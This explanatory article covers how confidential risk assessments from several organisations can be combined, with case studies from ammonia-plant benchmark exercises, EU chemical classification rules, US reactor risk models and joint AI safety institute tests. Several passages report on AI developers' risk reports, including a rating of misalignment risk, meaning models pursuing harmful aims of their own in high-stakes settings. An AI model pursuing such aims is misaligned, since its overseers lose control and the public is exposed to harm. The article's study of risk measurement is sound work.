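# Combining Confidential Risk Assessments from Several Organisations

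## What it means to pool confidential risk assessments

Pooling confidential risk assessments means combining several organisations' private judgements of risk into one result that others can use. The organisations might be chemical manufacturers, reactor operators, banks or developers of advanced AI models. Each usually knows more about its own products than outsiders do, and has commercial, legal or security reasons to keep some of that knowledge private. A regulator assessing the danger a whole industry poses therefore has to start from proprietary assessments, meaning assessments whose evidence or conclusions the owner keeps confidential. These will differ in method and scope. The combined result should be a shared risk profile, which sets out for each hazard what the organisations know, how sure they are of it and what none of them examined.

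"Risk pooling" also has an older meaning. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for an agreement to distribute risk among several parties, as people do when they insure one another against losses. When organisations pool assessments, they share only information, and each keeps its own risk.

### Hazards, risks and assessments

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a toxic solvent or an AI model's ability to help somebody build a weapon. A risk is how likely a defined harm is, together with how severe it would be. A drum of solvent is the same hazard in a locked store as in a school corridor, but the risk is much greater in the corridor. Britain's product safety regulator, OPSS, makes the same distinction in its 2021 lexicon, as does the international safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*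 (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes that standard as its guide for AI.

Not everybody uses the words this way. Aven and colleagues list seven acceptable definitions of risk and report that earlier attempts to agree on a single set of terms failed. This complicates pooling because two organisations can both write "risk: low" when one means the event is improbable and the other means its consequences would be bearable.

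A risk assessment is a reasoned judgement of a risk, together with the evidence, method and assumptions behind it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) distinguishes it from risk management, the continuous process of identifying and dealing with an organisation's risks. Organisations can pool assessments without handing over any of their decisions.

A risk assessment goes from evidence, through a method and assumptions, to a conclusion. For a developer worried about biological weapons, the evidence might come from an evaluation (a test of what a model can do) in which people with no laboratory training try to plan a dangerous procedure with the model's help. The method is the rule the developer uses to estimate, from their success rate, how much the model raises a real group's chance of success. The assumptions cover what tests can't measure, such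 as how many groups try in a year and how often the developer's safeguards stop them. The conclusion might be a risk of 1% a year.

AI risk estimates depend heavily on the middle of that chain. Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluations measure what a model can do, which is not enough to determine a risk, and that developers have little guidance on how to use the results in a risk model. Two developers can also report the same risk from very different assumptions. Suppose one assumes that ten groups a year make an attempt, each with a 0.1% chance of success, while another assumes a single group with a 1% chance. Both report a risk of about 1%. If intelligence agencies then learn of ten more groups, the first developer's estimate doubles to about 2% and the second's rises above 10%.

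Aven and colleagues describe risk in one of their papers as the triplet (C′, Q, K), where C′ is the specified consequences, Q is a measure of uncertainty (usually a probability) and K is the background knowledge behind both, including a judgement of how strong that knowledge is. A bare figure such as "1% a year" gives only Q. Safety engineers have long insisted on the consequences and the background knowledge too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes their practice of documenting risks formally and then placing that documentation inside an argument that justifies the conclusion.

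Every assessment also has a coverage, meaning the parties, hazards, systems and dates it includes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes company-wide Risk Reports, the second of which has a coverage date of 15 July 2026. According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report focuses on three catastrophic threats and leaves out others, such as mass displacement of jobs. It does cover "Model 2", a model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

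Omissions from a risk assessment can change its conclusion. Anthropic rated one risk "very low" in its February 2026 report. The company later found that it had run many contractor conversations with its bioweapon filters off, on platforms the report had not considered. It then revised the February rating to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the second report, Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that models pursue harmful aims of their own in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

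So the same pair of labels reflects a correction of coverage in one case and a response to new events in the other. Two results are comparable if a difference between them reflects the things assessed rather than how they were assessed. This is already hard to achieve between one company's own reports, six months apart.

### One object or many

A pile of confidential assessments can come about in two ways, and the pile looks much the same from outside.

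Sometimes several parties measure or estimate the same quantity, as when four laboratories test one solvent or five banks estimate the chance that one borrower defaults. If two results differ, at least one is inaccurate or based on less information. Pooling here means looking for the best single estimate, and extra assessors help if they don't all make the same mistake.

At other times, each company assesses its own product, and the reader wants an industry total or a comparison between companies. The results should differ because the products do. An extra assessor adds coverage but does not make the existing estimates more precise. Differences in method are also more harmful in this case, because the company with the most cautious staff can appear to be the most dangerous.

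An invented example shows the difference. Four developers consider the chance that their own models will contribute to a severe biological event over the coming year. Developer A says 1%, B says 2% and D says 0.5%, while C has not assessed it. The definition of the event, adapted from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), is a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon and more than 50 people die or are seriously injured.

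B and D assessed different models, so their estimates of 2% and 0.5% may both be right. If they had assessed the same model, the estimates would conflict, and someone should find out why. B's models may be more capable, or its safeguards weaker. But B may also have put more effort into elicitation, the work on prompts, tools and settings that brings out a model's best performance in a test, and so have found abilities that D's models share but D missed. It is impossible to tell from the figures alone which explanation is right. C's blank should not be read as a zero. An average of the three figures would describe a typical developer, while the industry's total risk depends on the rule used to combine them and on how correlated the developers' risks are.

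In practice, a single estimate mixes the two situations. A, B and D have all had to guess how many groups in the world want to carry out such an attack, which is the same number for all of them, while how well B's safeguards work is specific to B. A sensible procedure would separate these parts of the estimates, look for one best answer about the attackers, and let the developers' answers about their own models differ. This requires the developers to share more than their final figures.

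### Three designs

In the least intrusive design, each party submits only its final figure or label, and someone combines them. This is quick and reveals little, but all parties must assess the same event over the same period and answer in the same form. AI developers currently don't have to use the same form. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a developer may express a risk as a label such as "moderate", as a position in a matrix of probability and impact, or as a range of percentages and sums of money. A label such as "moderate" can't be added to a figure such as 0.5%. Requiring numbers would make the assessments easier to combine, but numbers can suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

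Pooled conclusions also hide shared sources. If A, B and D all based their view of attackers on the same published study, pooling their estimates counts that study three times, and readers cannot tell this from the figures.

Pooling the evidence deals with this. The parties submit test results, incident records and working assumptions, and an analyst draws one conclusion from all of it. The analyst could then spot the common study, or put A's assumption about attackers into D's calculation and see how much D's figure changes. But pooling evidence demands much more of the parties. Each has to document how it ran its tests as well as the results, because small differences in prompting can change a result, and a test that allows few attempts or weak tools can understate what a model can do.

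The analyst also needs a way to weigh different kinds of evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds robust data on some AI risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, but only modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory on others. Ziosi and colleagues list combining evaluations, usage data and incident reports into one model of risk as an unsolved problem. Developers are also especially reluctant to show rivals detailed results on dangerous capabilities. This design therefore usually calls for either a trusted intermediary, which sees everyone's inputs and releases only an agreed result, or secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs.

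In the remaining design, one body sets the existing assessments aside and reassesses every organisation by the same method. Some groups already do this with public material. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) runs every model under the same fixed conditions on 19 public benchmarks and groups the results under the four systemic risks that the EU code prioritises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers' published safety policies against one weighted list of criteria. Scores ranged from 0% to 50% on whether a developer describes how its capability assessments account for improvements made after training. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, set out in its *Progress Report* (2025) to assess whole companies with their cooperation and combine the results into an assessment of the industry.

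Reassessing every company with a single method makes the results comparable, but it takes labour and requires access to each company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which favours placing outside evaluators within developers, lists the developer's staff time among the burdens, though it expects some of the evidence to serve legal reporting duties as well. If the single method is wrong, it may well be wrong in the same direction for every company. The ranking of companies might still be right, but the industry total would be wrong, and there would be no second method to reveal the error.

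### When pooling is worth attempting

All of these designs require the parties to answer the same question, so they have to agree on the harm, its severity, the period, and what counts as contributing to the harm. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that one actor's view of good risk assessment may be "very different from another's". Ziosi and colleagues found that developers test for similar dangers but use the results differently. Some stop a release when a model reaches a capability threshold, while others strengthen their safeguards. Two companies that both report "below the threshold" may therefore be answering different questions.

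The assessments must also overlap in what they cover. The overlap is automatic when everyone assesses the same object. When each developer assesses only its own models, the assessments need to cover the same hazards and date from the same period, because in AI a gap of three months can mean a different generation of models. The parties can also create some overlap by all assessing a shared item, called an anchor, alongside their own. If A has studied only biological risks and B only cyberattacks, the honest course is to print the two results side by side and not combine them.

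The organisations then need a safe way to share their assessments. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to give trusted actors, such as their home governments, the details that they could not publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, notes that competitors who share commercially sensitive information directly with each other may raise concerns under competition law, and that sharing it through a third party or a government process eases those concerns.

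California has such a channel under SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. The office receives the summaries through its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* portal. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, and an analysis by the California Assembly records the change to confidential summaries.

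However, this channel does not itself pool the assessments. The office has no duty to combine them, and the aggregated report it must produce each year from 2027 covers safety incidents but not these assessments. Developers also choose their own methods, so the office may end up with answers like those of A, B and D and no common scale for combining them.

Finally, the pooled assessment should inform a decision that somebody has to make. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes risk assessment as a way to rank risks and to determine whether one has crossed a threshold that requires action. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a developer's risk tolerance as a budget to be divided among different capabilities. Its fictional example links a model's score on a hacking test to the security needed to keep the annual chance of a given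 economic loss below 1%.

A limit of that form determines how precise the pooling must be. If a regulator would act only when a single developer's figure passed 10% a year, the differences between A, B and D would hardly matter, and finding out about C would be more useful. With a limit of 1%, B is over, D is under and A is at the limit, so the main question is whether the three used comparable methods. If no decision depends on the result, it is hard to see why anyone should accept the effort and exposure of producing it.

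### The case of AI in late 2026

Such decisions already have to be made about AI. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report a fear among staff at both companies that their strongest internal models are too dangerous to release. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Outsiders cannot run public tests on a model they cannot access, so the developer's own assessment is often the main evidence available.

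Each company publishes those assessments separately. Anthropic expects to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, after removing confidential details. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the added transparency and hopes that other companies will follow, but observes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Wider adoption would produce more reports without making them comparable. Anthropic says in its policy that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, and that the world could end up less safe if one paused while others went ahead with weak protections. Separate reports therefore fall short, because a developer can describe its own share of the risk honestly without knowing the total.

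## How common standards changed hazard assessment for chemicals, process plants and reactors

Giving several teams the same object to assess is the cleanest way to find out how much of the difference between risk assessments comes from the assessors. Government AI safety institutes have begun to do this with AI models. European researchers did it twice with ammonia storage facilities, and the teams' results differed so much that comparing separate private assessments looks hopeless without some common rules.

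### Several teams, one ammonia store

The first attempt, the Benchmark Exercise on Major Hazard Analysis, ran from 1988 to 1990 with eleven teams from several EU countries. The project record on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists a sea terminal, a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, a pipeline and pressurised storage. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) recall in *ASSURANCE* that the final results differed very widely and that the exercise was not detailed enough to explain why.

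ASSURANCE, the project their paper introduces, ran from May 1998 to April 2001 and investigated the causes. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes its design. Seven teams took part, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the consultancy Det Norske Veritas, and institutes or universities in France, Greece, the Netherlands, Italy and Finland. They all analysed the same ammonia store, which had a large refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and arms for unloading ships and trucks.

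The plant's owner took part on condition that nobody could identify the site. The coordinators therefore invented its surroundings and weather, and placed more people nearby than lived there. The teams visited once, for two days, and the coordinators sent every later question and answer to everybody. The teams' reports stayed private, partly because they referred to confidential documents, so outsiders have only the coordinators' summary.

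Each team first looked for hazards with its own methods. All of them found the most important accidents, though in very different detail. They used words like "catastrophic" and "likely" to mean different things, and several teams redefined them from one project to the next. Six teams then estimated how often each accident would happen. The seventh counted how many independent barriers would have to fail first. This put the accidents in quite a different order, because a count of barriers doesn't account for how good each one is.

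The teams' risk estimates differed widely. Individual risk in this field is the yearly chance of death for someone who stays at one spot near the plant day and night. The zone where this risk exceeded 1 in 100,000 had an average radius of 125 metres in one team's estimate and 1,310 metres in another's. For an accident expected once in 100,000 years, the teams' estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000, or from 20 to 200 without the most pessimistic team.

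Every team that calculated this second figure put the plant above the Dutch limit, which would have allowed about 10 deaths at that frequency. The spread in their results therefore didn't affect whether the plant exceeded the limit. But the coordinators had exaggerated the local population, which put the plant well above the limit, so the agreement is weak evidence that teams would also agree about a plant close to it. The spread matters more to planners who need a distance. For the rupture of one pressurised tank, one team calculated that people might die up to 570 metres away, while another calculated 3,800 metres.

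### What the teams disagreed about

Some of the causes were very simple. In estimating how often a certain 10-inch pipe would rupture, the teams assumed pipe lengths between 10 and 900 metres. Some assumed that the pipe was in use all year, and one assumed 20 hours a year. The highest estimate of rupture frequency was 20,000 times the lowest.

Teams also defined the same accident differently. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the tank vanishes and releases everything into the air at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank breaks while the concrete wall around it holds the liquid, and one team assumed that 40% of the roof gives way. Lauridsen and colleagues gave scenario definition their highest rating for importance to the final result, above the choice of any model or database.

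Other differences came from judgement. Two teams could take different failure rates from the same reference book. This kind of variation was called "operational" uncertainty, to separate it from cases where nobody has the knowledge. One clear example of the latter was a spill of cold ammonia from a ship's broken tank onto water, where some dissolves and some evaporates. The teams' estimates of the evaporated share ran from 8% to 60%, and better paperwork would not have settled the difference.

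A team's own error bars are a poor guide to how far its results may differ from those of other teams. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems in which individual teams reported error ranges much narrower than the spread between the teams' results.

The coordinators then specified a common set of facts and asked for the frequencies again. Every pipe section was now 10 metres long, certain pipes ran for 8,000 hours a year, eight ships and ten trucks unloaded each year, and two of the ten pressurised tanks were in use. The table gives the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest for five of the accidents, before and after this change.

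| Accident | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch distribution pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 620 |
| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues report that estimates for most accidents still differed by a factor of between ten and a hundred, while the spread for the 10-inch pipe nearly disappeared. Their summary slightly overstates the improvement by naming the truck unloading arm as the only exception. Their own figures show that agreement on the ship unloading arm improved only modestly and that estimates for the truck's tank moved further apart. They do not explain why one team's figure for the tank rose more than six-hundredfold in the rerun.

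The unloading arm is the more instructive case. One team split the failure into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Published failure rates existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic and note that without it the spread would have been similar to the others. But trucks do sometimes drive off while still connected. The outlier may have been too high, or the other teams may have left out most of the ways the arm can fail. The exercise could not show which, because nobody knew the true rate.

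The teams agreed more on the ranking of the accidents by likelihood than on the numbers. In the first round, all six teams that used probabilities put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely events, and nearly all agreed about the most likely ones. In the rerun figures, however, two of the six no longer ranked the tank rupture last.

### From shared facts to a shared method

Common facts and definitions thus removed much of the disagreement, and different methods accounted for part of what was left. RIVM, the Netherlands' public health institute, tested the effect of common methods by comparing five sets of tools on an invented plant and asking all participants to follow the country's "coloured books", a series of official guides to risk calculation. The results differed by about a factor of ten, considerably less than in earlier exercises. Every participant still departed from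 the guides somewhere, either because of their software or for convenience, and participants differed more on steps that the guides described less fully. RIVM concluded that more progress would be difficult unless the guides became law.

The Netherlands went further. Since 2008, Dutch rules have prescribed a single computer program and manual for the risk calculations used in planning around such sites. This removes differences between programs, but not between the people who run them. Gant and colleagues (2025), in *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion*, compared 21 teams' predictions of how ammonia gas would spread after a release. In most cases where teams used the same model, their predictions still differed.

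In *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Abrahamsson (2002) reports that some twenty risk analyses from Sweden, which had no common standard, differed widely in their methods and assumptions and were hard for outsiders to check or reproduce. Abrahamsson therefore called comparing their results with a fixed limit on tolerable risk "a fairly arbitrary exercise". Abrahamsson wanted standards but doubted that one guideline could serve every industry, and proposed separate ones for sectors such as chemicals and transport.

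A European exercise a few years later tested inspectors instead of analysts. Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini (2007), in *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*, gave national teams from central and eastern Europe an existing risk study of a Hungarian plant, altered to hide the plant's identity. The teams reviewed the study as a regulator would and entered their results in the same software so that others could compare them. A body that pools confidential assessments would have to do something similar, since it would receive finished studies and rarely have time to redo them.

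### One scale for chemical hazards

For individual chemicals, governments agreed on a narrower standard that covers hazards but not risks. This standard, the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS), is a set of United Nations rules, first published in 2003, for using evidence about a substance to assign it a hazard class and a label.

For some hazards the rules are purely numerical. The category for acute toxicity by mouth depends on the LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A substance is in category 1 if its LD50 is 5 or less, category 2 up to 50, category 3 up to 300, category 4 up to 2,000 and an optional category 5 up to 5,000. Categories 1 to 3 carry the word "Danger" and a skull and crossbones, while category 4 carries "Warning" and an exclamation mark.

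Before the GHS, a substance with an LD50 of 257 was "toxic" under American workplace rules, which used that word for values from 50 to 500, but only "harmful" under European rules, where "toxic" stopped at 200. The two systems applied different cutoffs to the same rat data. The GHS removed this difference by setting common cutoffs, which place the substance in category 3.

The GHS also has a rule for mixtures that nobody has tested as a whole. If ingredient *i* makes up C*ᵢ* per cent of the mixture and has an acute toxicity estimate ATE*ᵢ* (usually its LD50), the estimate for the mixture follows from

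100 / ATE(mixture) = Σ (C*ᵢ* / ATE*ᵢ*).

If a cleaning fluid is 10% an ingredient with an LD50 of 100 and otherwise harmless, the right-hand side is 10/100, or 0.1. The mixture's estimate is therefore 1,000, which puts it in category 4, although the ingredient alone is in category 3. Two companies with the same recipe and the same data will get the same answer. The rule works for a manufacturer that keeps its recipe secret, because the public needs to see only the resulting category.

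Classifications still differ between countries, because each country adopts the GHS through its own laws and can choose which parts to take up. The EU leaves out category 5, and in 2023 it added classes of its own, including one for chemicals that disrupt hormones. A category also doesn't show how close a substance is to the boundary. If one laboratory measures an LD50 of 280 and another measures 320, the results barely differ, but only the first requires a skull and crossbones on the label.

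Judgement matters most for harms that develop slowly, such as cancer. A substance belongs in category 1A for cancer if human evidence shows that it causes the disease, in 1B if the evidence comes largely from animals, and in category 2 if the evidence is suggestive but weaker. Experts have no formula for choosing between these categories. They have to weigh the number of studies, their quality and whether tumours in rats indicate a risk to people, and two competent experts can read the same file and disagree. The GHS also does not require new tests, so two companies can follow the rules and classify the same substance differently because one has an old study and the other a recent one.

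### Making companies share one file

The EU tackled this problem of different files with REACH, its main chemicals regulation, adopted in 2006. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must normally register it with the European Chemicals Agency, ECHA. Companies that register the same substance must jointly submit the information on its hazards. One of them, the lead registrant, submits the studies and the proposed classification for the whole group. Each of the others then submits its own identity, quantities and uses.

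A solvent's toxicity is the same whichever company measures it, so five separate studies would be wasteful, particularly if each required its own animal tests. Exposure, however, differs from factory to factory. Under REACH, companies therefore pool their hazard data but may write the exposure part of the assessment together or separately. They share the costs of the studies under rules that must be fair, transparent and non-discriminatory, and a company that needs data from vertebrate tests must ask for an existing study before running a new one.

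A registrant can submit some of the hazard information separately if joint submission would cost it disproportionately more, if joint submission would reveal commercially sensitive information and cause substantial harm, or if it disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of information. It must explain its reasons to ECHA and remains part of the same joint registration. The last provision helps address concerns about forced consensus, because a company with a different view can put it on the record.

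ECHA publishes much of what it receives, but a company can ask it to withhold certain items from the public, such as some study summaries or the purity of a substance, if the company can justify the request. Other details, including exact tonnages and the links between a manufacturer and its customers, are normally confidential by law. The regulator sees the full file in either case. A company can also appoint a representative to deal with the other registrants so that they don't learn who it is.

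The registrants also have to keep some information from each other. Competition law discourages them from exchanging sales volumes or detailed recipes directly, yet they need to know whether they are making the same substance, and sometimes how much of it they make in total. They can use a trusted intermediary, which the chemicals industry calls a data trustee. The trustee might compare five recipes and report that four match, or add up five tonnages and report the sum. In a group of two, each company can subtract its own tonnage from the total to work out the other's, so a trustee needs a minimum group size for releasing results.

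A joint file makes every company's classification consistent, but not necessarily correct. The lead registrant may have chosen a weak study, and the other companies save money by accepting the choice. ECHA can check files and demand more data, but it examines only a portion of the files in depth.

### Where companies still disagree

The EU's Classification and Labelling Inventory, a public ECHA database, shows where companies still classify the same substance differently. Companies must report the classification of hazardous substances they sell, including many in quantities too small for registration. Those that report different classifications for one substance have a legal duty to make every effort to agree, but they have no deadline and no arbiter. The inventory displays the competing entries together, with the number of companies that reported each.

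Some of these differences are real. One producer's version may contain a cancer-causing impurity that another's lacks, and a fine powder can be more dangerous to breathe than a coarse one. Others come from old data, from a different reading of the same study, or from a company that copied its supplier's safety sheet years ago. A customer who sees two entries for one substance often can't tell why they differ.

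The EU amended the law in 2024 to make companies give a reason when they depart from the most severe classification in the inventory. This seems a sensible fix, because it leaves room for real differences and makes careless ones harder to maintain. It may also push companies towards the most severe entry, whether or not that entry is right, because agreeing with it requires no explanation.

The EU itself classifies the substances that cause the greatest concern, rather than waiting for companies to agree. A national authority can propose a harmonised classification, a committee of experts at ECHA gives an opinion, and the European Commission writes the result into law. The law now contains more than 4,000 entries, which bind every supplier. Having one body decide makes these classifications uniform, but it takes years for each batch of substances, and the remaining tens of thousands depend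 on the companies' own judgement.

Public bodies disagree too. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority set the safe daily intake of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, at 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment proposed a value a thousand times higher. Both had access to the scientific literature, but they differed about which effects in animals mattered and how to calculate a limit from them.

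The EU's "one substance, one assessment" laws, adopted in late 2025, are aimed at this kind of conflict. They move more of the scientific work to ECHA and other EU agencies, and require the agencies to cooperate and resolve differing opinions. ECHA must also build, within three years, a common data platform for information collected under dozens of laws. Authorities will be able to use confidential data on the platform, but the public will see only what the original laws allow.

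Companies will also have to notify ECHA of studies they commission for regulatory purposes. This will prevent them from leaving a study out of the file unnoticed because they dislike the result, which joint submission alone does not prevent. The laws do much less about disagreements between companies in the inventory. An agency that can see all the data can more easily notice a careless classification, but the company still makes the first judgement.

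### Every reactor its own model

Risk assessment was harder to standardise for nuclear power stations, because they are complicated and few are identical. In November 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked every operator to examine its plants for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. According to the NRC (1996), these Individual Plant Examinations were meant to show how severe accidents develop, find the most likely ones at each plant, give a better idea of their probability and, if necessary, reduce it. Comparing plants was not one of the aims, and each operator built its own model, much as large banks do for their credit risks.

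The main output was a core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year in which overheating damages the fuel. Analysts start with an event such as a loss of grid power and multiply its frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose a plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year, both of its diesel generators fail in 1% of those cases, and in a tenth of those nobody restores power before the batteries run down. This sequence contributes 0.03 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 3 in 100,000 per year. Analysts add up the frequencies of many such sequences to get the total.

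Suppose a neighbouring plant has a third generator, which fails in one of every ten cases where the others have failed. This better design makes the plant's risk figure ten times lower. But if its analyst assumes that the batteries run down sooner, leaving less chance of restoring power in time, the figure triples. The final figure then reflects both the plant's design and the analyst's assumption.

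The NRC tried to separate the two in NUREG-1560, a large comparison covering 75 submissions for 108 reactors. Camp, Dingman and colleagues summarise the part on reactor design in *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results*. Core damage frequencies varied both between and within reactor types. *Core damage frequency perspectives for BWR 3/4 and Westinghouse 4-loop plants* reports wide variability within each of two groups of broadly similar plants.

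According to the comparison, part of this came from real differences, mostly in the supporting systems: cooling water, electrical power, ventilation and compressed air. Two reactors of the same model can have quite different arrangements for these, and one failed cooling system can disable several safeguards at once. A comparison of reactor types alone would have missed these differences.

The remaining differences came from modelling. Some analysts gave credit for backup equipment that others ignored. Analysts also used different failure rates and different probabilities of operator error under pressure. In many pressurised water reactors, the seals on the main coolant pumps can leak if they lose their own cooling, and analysts disagreed about how quickly and how badly they would leak. That assumption alone could noticeably change a plant's total. The NRC could explain why the figures differed,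 plant by plant, but it could not rank the plants fairly without redoing the work.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, complained that the NRC required operators to calculate accident probabilities but set no minimum standard for the calculations. It added that the results were too optimistic because the studies considered only damage to the reactor core and ignored the spent fuel stored in pools nearby. A standard for the calculations could have made the studies easier to compare, but it would not by itself have extended them to spent fuel.

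### A standard, and a second model

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a standard for probabilistic risk assessment in 2002, and later expanded it with the American Nuclear Society. The standard sets out what an adequate model must contain, such as a systematic search for events that can start an accident and a treatment of failures that share a cause, but mostly doesn't prescribe how to do these things. Its requirements come in levels, so a rough model can support a minor decision, but decisions with more at stake need more detailed models. Outside reviewers check the model against the requirements and record where it falls short. The NRC accepts the standard, with some reservations, as a way for operators to show that their models are good enough for a regulatory decision.

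A common standard mainly removes omissions. A model that omits ventilation failures should no longer pass review, and a regulator who receives two models can expect both to have the same scope. Operators can still choose between acceptable methods. Two operators can both meet the standard while using different techniques to estimate human error, and their totals will differ for that reason. The standard requires operators to document such choices, which makes them easier to find.

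The NRC also has its own set of models, one for each operating plant or group of near-identical reactors. The Idaho National Laboratory builds these Standardized Plant Analysis Risk models from common elements, with failure rates based on industry-wide experience and a single method for assessing human error. The NRC uses them to judge how serious an inspection finding or equipment failure is. If two plants report the same fault, the NRC can calculate its importance in the same way for both.

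So each American reactor has two models, one by the operator, who knows the plant best, and one by the regulator, who models all plants in the same way. When the models disagree, engineers from the two sides can go through the sequences to find out why. The models are not fully independent, because the NRC's modellers rely on the operators for plant information and have compared their results with the operators' models. An error in a drawing could end up in both. Having two models is still a better check than having either alone, and the ammonia teams had no comparable check.

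### When the common method is wrong

The cases above include some likely examples of an error that a uniform method passes on to everyone who uses it. NUREG-1560 covered accidents that begin with failures inside the plant, including floods, but left out internal fires. Analysts could have agreed on every number in it and still missed the risk from fires. Separate studies later found that at some reactors, fires contributed at least as much to the risk of core damage as all the included events combined.

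According to an industry guideline that Abrahamsson quotes, estimates made by the same method have similar uncertainties, so the ranking is defensible even if the absolute values are not. Abrahamsson adds that this holds only if the alternatives are alike. Two routes for one road qualify, but road and rail transport of the same chemical may not.

Suppose the lone pessimistic team assessing the ammonia store was right about truck unloading arms, and a national standard adopted the majority's much lower figure. Every site's estimated risk would be too low, but the standard would understate the risk far more for a site that receives its ammonia by truck than for one with a pipeline. So the ranking of sites would be wrong as well as the total. Errors cancel only if they affect every party about equally, and they often won't when organisations have different products.

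The same problem appears when the method's unit of analysis is too small. American risk studies traditionally assessed one reactor at a time, although many sites have two or more that share equipment and can suffer the same earthquake. The NRC worked out the risk of a whole site, including its reactors, spent fuel pools and dry store for old fuel, only in a recent project. To estimate how often both reactors would be damaged together, the analysts first had to trace the dependencies between them, which single-reactor studies do not contain, however well standardised they are.

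But variety is a poor safeguard by itself. The seven ammonia teams' assessments varied widely, but mostly in pipe lengths, readings of one phrase and picks from the same tables. These differences didn't make the average more likely to be right. With a common method, at least, an analyst who finds a bad failure rate can correct it everywhere at once. Rae, Alexander and colleagues (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, argue that defending good risk assessment against bad is useless without reliable ways to find the flaws in a particular assessment. They list known flaws for reviewers to check. Such a list is easier to apply when every assessment has the same structure, but it can't include a flaw that nobody has thought of.

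Comparing predictions with measurements can catch some of those. Gant and colleagues tested their 21 teams' predictions against gas concentrations measured in field trials in the 1980s and 1990s. At any given distance, predictions differed from the measurements by up to one or two orders of magnitude. With suitable inputs, however, most models met the usual criteria for acceptable agreement, and no type of model was clearly the best. This is evidence that a regulator could standardise on any of several models without introducing a large common error, at least for releases like those in the trials. It also suggests that the regulator should put more effort into standardising the inputs than into choosing the model.

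No comparable trial exists for the yearly chance that a large tank ruptures or a reactor core melts, because the events are too rare. The closest substitute is for somebody else to apply a second method to the same facts. By having only a sample of sites assessed both ways, a regulator could learn roughly how much the results depend on the method, while still using the standard one for comparisons. The second team would need the same definitions and plant data as the first, or the results could again differ because of inputs such as pipe lengths.

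## Making AI developers' safety evaluations comparable

The closest AI equivalent of the ammonia exercises is a series of joint tests by government AI safety institutes. Several institutes tested the same model on the same questions, so most of the difference between their scores came from how they ran the tests. The models are old, so we can learn little about current ones from the scores. The disagreements are still useful because developers make the same choices about how to run the tests when they privately test their own models.

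### Three institutes, one model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) ran its first joint test in October and November 2024. Teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and two of them used the same examples. Their scores still differed by more than 5 percentage points.

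The teams then shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. One was the token limit, which caps the length of the model's response (a token is a word or part of a word). A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning never gives an answer. The other was output parsing, the rule a program uses to find the final answer in the model's text. If the correct answer is "42" and the model writes "42 apples", a strict rule may mark it wrong.

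After the teams corrected these settings, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American team's 96.4% and the British team's 94.8%. Singapore's measured failure rate therefore fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, although the model had not changed. The original gap was roughly ten times the error margins of 0.5 and 0.6 points that the American and British teams reported. As in the European exercises, the teams' error margins were a poor guide to how much their results differed.

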